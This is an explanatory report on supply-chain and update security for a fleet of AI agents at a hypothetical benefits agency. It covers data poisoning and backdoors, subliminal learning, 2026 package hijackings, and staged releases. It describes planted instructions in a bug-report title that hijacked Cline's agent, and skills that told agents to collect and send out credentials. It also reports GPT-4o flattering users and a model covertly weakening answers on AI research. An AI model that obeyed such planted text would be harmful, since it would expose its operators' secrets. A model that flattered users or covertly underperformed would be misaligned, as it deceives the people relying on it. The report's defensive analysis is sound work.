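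An unreliable backdoor is often enough for an attacker. Suppose a phrase in a letter makes the agency's agent draft a fraudulent payment 30% of the time. If each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends ten such letters has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one fraudulent draft. Head office might therefore face the kind of backdoor that the detectors handled badly.

Detectors can also raise false alarms, because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can look like deliberate backdoors. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas that the programme did not properly cover. They describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. The perfect scores came from a competition, whereas an attacker elsewhere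 could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, which leaves far too many possibilities to search.

Head office may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can weaken a backdoor but cannot be certain that nothing remains. Developers seem to have similar difficulties with other faults in models. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 753 posts from developers' public discussions of AI security and found that solutions to problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

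### How one office can corrupt the next version

Head office may also want to fine-tune the next model on the corrections caseworkers make to the agent's drafts every day, because these show where the agent goes wrong. Material from one office can then change the agent's behaviour in the other 399.

Suppose each office sends in 1,000 letters with corrected drafts, 400,000 examples in total. An intruder who controls one office's records can then poison at most 0.25% of the examples. That small share is not reassuring, because Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture that taught it to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. They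 got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the Llama model continued to refuse harmful requests.

If 250 examples were enough at the agency, the intruder would need to corrupt only a quarter of one office's contribution, or about 0.06% of the total. The 250 figure comes from the gibberish experiment, and the real number would depend on the behaviour the intruder wanted to plant. The intruder would also need to control both the letters and the corrected drafts. A claimant who only sends in strange letters has much less influence, because an honest caseworker decides the right answer to each letter.

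### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, suggest that searching the offices' material for anything suspicious before training on it may not always be enough. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although the numbers never mentioned cats. The effect occurred only when the student and the teacher had the same base model.

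A fleet normally meets this condition, since every instance has the same weights and head office will often build the next version from the same base. The teacher's preference came from its instructions, with its weights unchanged. So if an office's agent picked up planted text and head office trained on what the agent wrote, the agent could in principle act as a teacher.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) questions how widely the effect occurs. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the paper's experiments, mainly with the open models Qwen and Gemma, the effect was typically strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned. It did not appear with Llama 3.1.

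The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals. After training with Qwen's usual system prompt, it mentioned them in up to 50% of answers when that prompt was present, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behaviour.

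This is less reassuring for a fleet than for AI models in general. The agency might well use LoRA to save money, and it would probably train and run its agent with the same system prompt, which is when the effect tends to be strongest. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation based on LoRA may not cover those models.

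However, all of a student's training data in these experiments came from a single teacher. At the agency, one office's numbers or drafts would be mixed with those of 399 others, and the experiments by Nief and colleagues do not show whether a preference would survive that. The spread of a preference for wolves is also weak evidence that a tendency to make fraudulent payments would spread. Nor do the experiments give any reason to think that instances pass on preferences just by exchanging messages, because the student has to be trained on the teacher's output. The fairly narrow practical lesson is that if head office discovers that an intruder has controlled one office's agent, it should remove everything that agent wrote from the training data, including the parts that look harmless.

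### Safeguards at the centre

Requiring a second person to approve every change is an easy way to protect code, prompts and settings. An intruder with one developer's password then cannot change the master version through the normal process. The rule does not stop changes made outside that process. According to CodeWall, an outsider could write directly to Lilli's database, where no approval step would have applied. Head office would also need a program that compares the live prompt and settings with the approved versions every few minutes and raises an alarm if they differ. Reviewers cannot read weights, so approving a new model mostly means confirming where the file came from.

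A provenance record lists each version's base model, training data and libraries, and the people who approved them. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators of critical infrastructure use provenance controls and an AI bill of materials, a full list of components. If a supplier announces that one of its models was poisoned, head office can look up which of its own versions use that model. But the record only describes origins, so it won't reveal a poisoned document from a reputable source, and the training data entry will be empty if the supplier doesn't disclose that data.

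Head office can also restrict what goes into retraining. It should limit each office to a fixed number of examples, since limiting each office's percentage of the data would do little, given the results of Souly and colleagues. With at most 100 examples per office, an attacker who needed 250 would have to break into three offices. But the agency could then use only 40,000 of its 400,000 examples, and nobody knows what number would be safe for its particular task. Training only on text that caseworkers wrote themselves would largely avoid the risk of subliminal learning, although caseworkers who edit the agent's drafts tend to keep most of the wording.

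Behavioural testing is the only one of these safeguards that examines what the finished system does. Head office could keep 1,000 old letters with known correct answers and run them through every new version. This would catch a clumsy change to the system prompt at once, but would be less reliable against a rare fault. If a change affects one letter in 1,000 at random, the test has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it.

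Testing with the old letters is far less likely to reveal a backdoor, because they almost certainly don't contain the trigger. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and trying a million a day would take more than 300,000 years. Trigger inversion avoids this blind search but generally requires access to the weights, which the supplier of a hosted model is unlikely to give the agency.

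## Malicious updates and how signing limits them

An attacker who cannot change the master version may still be able to send the offices a file that appears to come from it. Offices with local copies run this risk at every update. In several attacks on AI software in 2026, the attackers gave users malware under a project's name without changing the project's source code.

### Six steps from head office to the offices

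The update channel runs from a build server at head office to an installer in each of the 400 offices. The effect of an attack depends on the step it hits:

| Step | What happens at the agency | What the offices rely on | What an attacker gains there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | A server combines code, libraries, weights and settings into one package | The server and everything it downloads | Malware in a package that head office then signs |
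| Sign | Head office signs the package with its secret key | The secrecy of the key | The ability to pass off any file as head office's |
| Publish | Staff upload the package to a download server | The login for that server | The ability to swap or hold back packages |
| Fetch | Each office's updater downloads the package | The server's answer about which version is newest | The ability to offer an old version, or none |
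| Verify | The updater checks the signature against a stored public key | The updater and its copy of the key | Acceptance of forged packages at that office |
| Install | The updater replaces the old files and restarts the agent | The installer, which has wide permissions | Code that runs with those permissions |

An attacker gains the most by compromising the build step, because head office then signs the malware and the signature check succeeds in every office. SolarWinds, which makes network management software, suffered such an attack in 2020. Intruders in its build system added a backdoor to an update, SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

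Signing should make a stolen login for the download server much less useful, because the thief can upload a package but cannot sign it. This protection disappears if the same credential lets someone do both. Developers get most of their Python libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI) and most of their JavaScript libraries from a similar index, npm. On both, a project's publishing credential has often been enough to release a new version, and that credential may be stored on a developer's laptop or a build server.

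### What a valid signature proves

Head office signs a hash of the file rather than the whole file. A hash is a type of checksum that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The updater in each office computes the hash of the file it received and checks it against the signature. Nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the secret key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. If someone steals the key, the thief's signature looks exactly like the owner's. An office also cannot tell from the signature whether head office built the package from the code its reviewers approved, or whether a newer version exists, so a two-year-old update with a well-known flaw still has a valid signature.

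### Two releases from Microsoft's account

Microsoft's agent-framework is a free toolkit for building AI agents, and head office might well use something like it. Read (2026) reports in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that somebody uploaded version 1.26.1 to PyPI on 17 November 2026, at 20:35 UTC, containing a program for stealing credentials. PyPI withdrew it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

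Both releases came from the genuine publisher account. The second upload shows that the attacker still had access after PyPI withdrew the first. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* says that none of the security companies' reports explain how the attacker got the right to publish.

Each release installed a small startup file that Python runs automatically, so the theft began the next time any Python program started in that environment, whether or not anyone used the toolkit. The malware searched for keys to Azure, GitHub, OpenAI and other services, and requested new ones from cloud services. The toolkit still worked normally, because both releases loaded the genuine core of version 1.26.0.

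An automated check could have spotted the first release. Developers normally tag the source code for each release with its version number. Microsoft's public code had no tag for 1.26.1 and did not contain the malware, so Read and his co-authors suspected that the attacker had built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly.

Attackers had used much the same method against another Microsoft package, durabletask, on 19 May. They published three malicious versions within 35 minutes through a compromised maintainer account, according to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-207*. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no sign that anyone had broken into the project's source code on GitHub, where developers store and share code.

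### How attackers obtain publishing credentials

Cline is an AI assistant for programmers. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News. The damage was probably small, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the update did not start its background service.

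How the attacker got in matters more for the benefits agency. Cline used an AI agent to read bug reports, which anyone could submit on GitHub. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could put an instruction in a report's title and get the agent to run commands. The attacker could then fill a shared storage area with more than 10 gigabytes of junk to push out the legitimate files, and replace them with altered ones. The nightly release job would load the altered files and expose the publishing credentials. According to The Hacker News, the attack on Cline followed this route.

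Head office could create the same vulnerability by letting an agent sort the offices' fault reports on a machine connected to the build server. A sentence in a fault report could then lead to a malicious update for all 400 offices.

The attack on LiteLLM, a free program that lets software call many companies' models, began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process used to look for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Build systems that fetched an existing version by its tag instead received malware that collected their credentials.

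LWN reports that the stolen credentials included a LiteLLM developer's PyPI login. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 13 minutes apart. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence pointed to a direct upload that bypassed the official build process.

An engineer discovered the attack because the malware contained a bug. The malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on until the machine froze. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy believes the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug (InfoQ, 2026).

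The security company CloudSEK lists more than 2,500 companies in its own "reconstructed exposure dataset". These companies may have been exposed, but the list doesn't establish that anyone used their credentials. Most of the exposure also seems to predate the LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that data collection had begun before 24 March for 2,085 of them, which points to Trivy as the source.

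### Publishers who turn malicious, and updates that spread themselves

In the cases above, an outsider took over a trusted publisher's account. An attacker can also earn users' trust before attacking. Skills are files of instructions for a particular task that an agent can follow, and users can download them from public registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes findings by the security company Zenity Labs about skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

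Attackers there copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After the copies gained users, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect passwords and keys and send them out. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though this number counts repeat installs by the same users and does not show how many received the malicious instructions. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete their own copies.

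A stolen publishing credential can also let an attack spread without further effort by the attacker. Shai-Hulud is a worm that searches infected machines for such credentials and tries to republish the victim's packages with itself inside. On 8 October 2026, researchers found it in a package from Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents in isolated environments, about 11 minutes after the package was published. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the isolation did not help because developers install the package on their ordinary machines.

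A worm in 2026 also led OpenAI to replace certificates and withdraw trust from the old ones, a process called rotation. A code-signing certificate links a company's name to its public key, and operating systems use it to check whether a program is genuine. A thief who copies the matching private key can sign malware in the company's name, and the signature remains valid until the certificate is no longer trusted. Rotation takes time because users need new versions of the company's programs, signed with the new key, before trust in the old certificate is withdrawn.

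SANS Internet Storm Center lists OpenAI among the downstream victims of another attack, which used a malicious version of a code editor extension. That version had a verified-publisher badge and was available for only about 18 minutes.

### Estimating how many users a release reaches

A rough estimate of the number of downloads of a malicious release is

N ≈ r × t

where r is the package's usual number of downloads per minute and t is the number of minutes before removal. For agent-framework, TechRadar used a rate of 6,900 downloads a day, or about 4.8 a minute, and arrived at about 150 downloads. That matches the 31 minutes of the first release. Adding the eight minutes of the second brings the estimate to about 187.

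| Case | Usual downloads per minute | Minutes available | Estimate | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework | 4.8 | 39 | 187 | At most 50 transmissions captured by the attacker |
| Tensorlake | 1.2 | 11 | 13 | None |
| LiteLLM, shorter period | 1,700 | 46 | 78,000 | 46,996 downloads |
| LiteLLM, longer period | 1,700 | 152 | 258,000 | Over 119,000 downloads |

LiteLLM has two rows because the sources disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a count by Daniel Hnyk that covers 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to withdrawal.

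Both LiteLLM estimates are well above the counts, largely because many users had pinned the package to one fixed version, so their installations ignored newer ones. PyPI infers from its own figures that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were not pinned. The usual download rate also doesn't reflect differences between a busy afternoon in California and the middle of the night.

The number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims. A build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, and security companies download new releases to examine them. Conversely, a single download can end up in a product that thousands of people use. Many victims will not know that they use the package. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which accepted the malicious versions. According to FutureSearch, an engineer's machine downloaded one of those versions six minutes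 after its upload, as part of another program.

The harm in the agent-framework case is easier to estimate. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that stored at most 100 transmissions per address, and Read and his co-authors confirmed that it had captured no more than 50. One infected machine could send several transmissions, so the number of victims may be lower. But each transmission could contain working credentials for a whole company's cloud account.

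The formula works differently for the agency's own updates. Suppose the 400 offices check for updates once an hour, each at a random minute. A malicious release available for 31 minutes would reach about 207 of them (400 × 31/60). If they checked once a day at random times, it would reach about nine. If they all checked at two in the morning, it would reach all of them if it was available then, and none otherwise.

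A malicious library that head office downloads for its build can also enter the next version of the agent and reach every office with the agency's own signature. Removing it may take longer than removing malware from a public package. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM, and security companies watch popular packages closely, but nobody outside the agency is likely to examine its private updates.

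### The Update Framework

Many update systems rely on one secret key, and anyone who steals it can send any update to every machine the system serves. Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine proposed The Update Framework in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). They assumed that attackers will eventually steal some keys and designed the framework to limit what a thief can do with them.

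The framework divides the work of signing between separate roles, each with its own keys. Under the names now in use, the main roles are:

- Root signs the list of keys that the offices should trust for every role.
- Targets signs the list of approved packages, with the hash and length of each.
- Snapshot signs a record of which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine new code with an old list of settings.
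- Timestamp signs a short notice that identifies the latest snapshot and expires soon, perhaps after a day.

Staff can keep the root and targets keys offline, on devices in a safe, because they need them only to issue a new release or change keys. The timestamp key has to be on a server because it is needed every day to sign a new notice. This makes it the easiest key to steal, but a thief who has only this key cannot approve a new package.

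An office's updater starts with the list of trusted keys. It fetches the timestamp notice, checks its signature and expiry date, and uses it to find the right snapshot, which leads to the current list of approved packages. It then downloads the package and compares the package's hash and length with those on the list. If any check fails, the office keeps its current version.

These checks also cover two attacks that a simple signature does not. In a replay attack, the attacker offers an old version with a known flaw and a genuine signature. The signed lists have version numbers that may only increase, so an office that has received list 12 rejects list 11. An attacker can also withhold updates, for example by blocking the download server after head office has fixed a dangerous flaw. Without expiry dates, this would look the same as having no new updates. If the latest notice expires after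 one day, the updater can detect the problem by the next day and alert staff, but somebody still has to bring the missing fix by another route.

### Two keys out of three

The framework also allows a role to require signatures from k of its n keys. Suppose the agency gives three release officers one targets key each and requires any two of them to sign a new version. An attacker who steals one key then cannot release anything.

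If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03% a year, about one thirty-fourth of the risk with a single key. The arrangement also copes with absences. If each officer is unavailable 5% of the time, a single keyholder would hold up urgent releases 5% of the time. Two of the three officers are unavailable together only about 0.7% of the time. Requiring all three signatures would be safer against theft, but at least one officer would be missing 14% of the time.

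The benefit depends on keeping the keys separate. If all three officers use the same type of laptop under the same administrator, one break-in could expose every key. If a tenth of the risk comes from such shared causes, as in the earlier example of the 400 offices, the chance of losing at least two keys quadruples to about 0.12%. Storing the keys on separate hardware devices in different buildings would reduce this shared risk.

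If someone steals one key, the holders of the root keys sign a new list of trusted keys that replaces the stolen one. Each site gets the new list at its next update and stops accepting the stolen key. The root role must also be protected by several keys, because anyone who controls it can appoint new signers for every other role.

Two honest officers can still sign malware if both accept whatever the build server gives them. For ordinary code, they can reduce this risk by building the package on separate machines and comparing the hashes, if the build process gives identical results each time. This would expose a break-in at one build machine, but not a malicious library that both had downloaded.

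### Attestations, public logs and signed models

A build attestation is a statement, signed by the build service, that records which version of the source code and which build process produced a package. The sites could require one for every update. A package that an intruder built on a private machine would not have one, even if the intruder had permission to upload it.

PyPI offers attestations together with Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire soon after use, so an old token is useless to a thief. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after it was attacked, and Cline moved to a similar system on npm. PyPI says attestations allow users to detect a release that did not come through a project's usual process, but in 2026 users still largely had to check for themselves. After the Cline attack, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted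 by The Hacker News, advised users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear and projects to disable their old tokens.

Public release logs record every signature or release in a list that anyone can read and nobody can change unnoticed. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, runs such a log. Head office could compare the log with its own records every hour and raise an alarm about any release its staff had not made.

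Such a log is useful mainly for private updates, since every new version of a package on PyPI is already public. Without a log, an attacker with the signing keys could send a special version to a single office without the other 399 seeing it. If the updaters reject any package that is missing from the log, the attacker has to leave a record that head office can find. The log needs to contain only hashes, so it does not reveal the agency's software.

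The same methods work for weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in 2025. It computes a hash for every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect a changed or missing file. This protects the agency if somebody swaps the weights on a download site, but not if the training data was poisoned, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. It is unclear how many model publishers use such tools.

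Since March 2026, LiteLLM has also signed its container images, which are ready-to-run packages of the program. It recommends fetching the public key using a code that identifies one exact version of the source file. Users can instead fetch the key by tag, but attackers could move the tag, as they did with Trivy.

### Which safeguards would have worked?

None of these safeguards would have stopped every attack. The table assumes that users' software had enforced each one:

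| Safeguard | agent-framework | Cline | LiteLLM | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three offline keys | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required build attestation | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| Public release log | Warning only | Warning only | Warning only | No |
| Fixed version with a hash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the user accepts an update |
| Three-day wait | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

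Offline keys would have helped with Cline and LiteLLM, because the attackers apparently had only publishing credentials. Whether they would have helped with agent-framework is less certain, since the cause is unknown. None of the identity checks would have helped with the skills, because the attackers were the publishers and could have signed the malicious versions with their own keys.

Attestations can also fail if the attacker gets inside the build process. According to SOCRadar, the attackers who compromised Trivy triggered the project's own release process to build a malicious version. An attestation for that version could have been accurate. Khan's route into Cline also went through the release process, so a more patient attacker might have obtained a genuine attestation there too.

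Fixing library versions takes little effort and works against most of these attacks. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every library, and the installer rejects anything else. LiteLLM's own container image was not affected by the attack because it used fixed versions. A lock file would also have protected users of agent-framework unless they updated it while the malicious releases were available, since a build with version 1.26.0 on file would have continued to install 1.26.0. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lock files would not have protected these users, because the malicious releases came from the genuine publisher. As FutureSearch points out, a developer's lock file protects the developer's own builds but not the people who later install the developer's library.

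A waiting period helps because people found most of these releases within hours. A head office that refused any library release less than three days old would have avoided every malicious version of agent-framework, Cline and LiteLLM. Waiting works only if somebody else examines the new release in the meantime, and it would not stop malware that stayed inactive for a week. It also delays urgent fixes. PyPI therefore recommends combining it with a scanner for known flaws, and notes that two common update tools let security fixes skip the wait by default.

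## Releasing updates in stages

A valid signature shows that head office sent an update, but the update may still be faulty. Head office can limit the damage with a staged release, sending the update to a few sites first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. The most expensive failure caused by an update released without this precaution was at a security company.

### The CrowdStrike outage

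CrowdStrike sells software that monitors its customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a file of new detection rules that made them crash. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, as it reported in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

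The file contained settings rather than program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because all earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field. One of the rules in the July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 fields.

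Withdrawing the file helped only computers that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike's software includes a driver that Windows loads early in start-up, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded a correction. On many computers, somebody had to start a repair mode and delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

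CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions did not cover detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks. Four earlier sets of rules of the same type had caused no trouble.

After the outage, CrowdStrike added the missing memory check and a test for every field. It also began releasing detection rules in stages, with a waiting period after each, and let customers decide when and where to install them. A staged release would almost certainly have kept the July outage small, because the crashes were immediate and obvious.

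The benefits agency could easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake by releasing new weights and code in stages but sending system prompt changes to all 400 offices at once, because a line of text seems harmless.

### AI updates that changed behaviour

A faulty AI update often leaves the system running but makes its answers worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

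OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users first, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively.

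This was a measurement failure, since people often like being flattered. The agency would run a similar risk if it judged a new version by how rarely caseworkers correct its drafts. A version that explained its decisions more persuasively could be corrected less often while getting more payments wrong.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that were harder to notice. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

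Anthropic deployed updates to small groups first, but neither this nor its benchmarks revealed the problems. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic only opened an investigation in late August. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded, which makes real ones easier to dismiss.

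Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more problems in 2026, this time with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The first arose when Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It told users about the change, but many found the results worse. The second was a bug in a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. The tool kept deleting it at every later turn and became forgetful. The third came from a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

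| Fault | Time until a fix or reversal began | Checks that did not prevent the release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 3 days | Standard tests and a trial with some users |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Benchmarks and small first groups |
| Foreign characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | The same |
| Likely words discarded | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | The same |
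| Less reasoning by default | 34 days | Internal tests, which showed only a slight loss |
| Reasoning deleted repeatedly | 15 days | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| Limit on the length of answers | 4 days | Several weeks of internal testing |

After the last of these releases, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. It promised to run such tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public, because unrelated experiments in the internal version had helped hide the deletion bug.

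### How large should the first stage be?

The chance that somebody recognises a fault at least once during the first stage is

1 − (1 − rq)^n

where r is the share of requests in which the fault occurs, q is the chance that somebody recognises it when it occurs, and n is the number of requests handled in the first stage.

Suppose a new version of the agency's agent makes a particular mistake in one in every 2,000 letters, and each office handles 200 letters a day.

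| First stage | Letters | Chance if staff recognise every case | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 offices for one day | 800 | 33% | 4% |
| 4 offices for three days | 2,400 | 70% | 11% |
| 40 offices for one day | 8,000 | 98% | 33% |
| 40 offices for seven days | 56,000 | Practically 100% | 94% |

If caseworkers recognise only one mistake in ten, head office needs ten times as many letters for the same chance of finding the fault. Training caseworkers to spot and report odd drafts can therefore be as useful as adding offices to the first stage. A 95% chance of finding the fault requires about 3/(rq) letters. If staff recognise every mistake, this is 6,000 letters, or seven and a half days' work for four offices.

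One recognised mistake may not be enough to stop a release, because the old version made mistakes too. Suppose the agent already got 1% of drafts wrong. In 8,000 letters, head office would expect 80 wrong drafts, give or take about 9, and the new fault would add only four, too few to detect from the total. Thai characters in a letter to a claimant in Leeds would stand out, but a slightly wrong amount would look like any other error. Head office should ask caseworkers to record the kind of mistake they find, and compare the first offices with similar offices that still have the old version.

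The formula also assumes that the fault is equally likely in every letter. If the fault affects only letters about seasonal work, four city offices might not see it for months, so the first stage should include large and small offices with different kinds of claimants and different hardware.

Releasing an update to a few offices first limits the harm a fault can do while staff look for it. A fault that would produce 40 wrong drafts a day across all 400 offices would produce two every five days in four offices.

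### Faults that a first stage cannot reveal

If a fault never occurs in the first stage, r is zero and so is the chance of finding it, no matter how large n is or how long the wait.

This is normal with a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until all 400 offices have the update before posting the first letter that contains the trigger. The first offices would report that the new version works well, because it would have worked well on every letter they had seen.

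Honest mistakes can also stay hidden for a while. If benefit rates change every April, a version released in February may handle two months of letters correctly and then miscalculate thousands of payments in a week. Head office can check for this by running last April's letters through the new version before releasing it, but it can't run a similar test for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

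### Urgent security fixes

Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers can exploit. Once the fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack sites that still run the old one. Even the agency's private software is exposed in this way if the flaw is in a public library it uses.

Suppose head office sends a fix to four offices first, to 40 three days later, and to the other 360 three days after that. Those 360 offices remain vulnerable for six days. If an attacker needs two days to turn the published fix into a working attack, that leaves four days to use it against them.

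How quickly to release a security fix depends on whether an attack during the wait or a fault in the fix is the greater danger. If the chance of a serious attack is 1% per day, waiting six days carries a risk of about 6%. A faster release is then better unless the fix has more than a 6% chance of causing equally serious harm that the wait would have prevented. Head office will rarely know either probability precisely, but it can often tell which is larger. For example, an attack is probably the greater risk if criminals are already exploiting the flaw elsewhere or if the fix changes only one line of code.

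A very short first stage is usually a sensible compromise. An hour is enough to find almost any fault that crashes the system immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, and skipping the stage would save very little time. But four offices handle only about 100 letters in an hour, so they have just a 5% chance of encountering a fault that affects one letter in 2,000.

Head office can also reduce the danger while the full fix goes through its stages, for example by switching off the affected tool or holding the affected payments for a manual check. But a temporary measure like this is also an update, so it needs at least the short first stage.

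### Running several versions at once

During a staged release, two claimants in the same circumstances may get different decisions because their offices are running different versions. That weakens one of the agency's reasons for using a central system, and a claimant who appeals may reasonably ask which version handled the claim. Each office therefore has to record the version number with every draft.

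Running several versions at once also makes faults harder to trace. If head office is releasing three changes at once, and each office may or may not have received each one, up to eight combinations could be in use. Anthropic had this difficulty in 2026, when three changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline in quality. Finishing one release before starting the next is safer, but if each release takes a month, the agency can make only about twelve updates a year.

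Old versions need support for as long as any office uses them. Staff have to test urgent fixes on each one and make sure that all of them can still read the same case files. The agency should set a deadline for every office to install the new version, or a few offices will probably still be running the old one years later.

### Pinning a version

If the agency uses a hosted model, the supplier might change it without head office starting a release. Head office can partly prevent this by pinning the model, which means requesting one exact version by name. It can then test a new version and move a few offices to it before the rest. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended exact versions for systems in regular use, rather than aliases, which are general names that move to the newest version, typically within a week of its release.

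Pinning fixes a model's weights, but Anthropic warns that the software that directs requests, the safety filters and the method for choosing each word can all change under the same model name. The bugs of August 2025 were in this surrounding software, so pinning would not have protected customers from them. Suppliers also eventually retire old models, which forces customers to switch to others.

A supplier can also deliberately make a model behave differently for some requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would give weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and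 said it would make the restriction visible. An older model, Opus 4.8, would answer such requests, and users would see this each time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

A customer would have been very unlikely to find the hidden version of this restriction by testing. A random sample of 200 requests from all traffic has only about a 6% chance of including an affected one, and a benefits agency's letters would probably never include one.

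### Testing which model is being served

An office with a local copy can check its weights against head office's signed hashes. An office using a hosted model sees only the model's answers. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because the supplier can configure any model to give any name.

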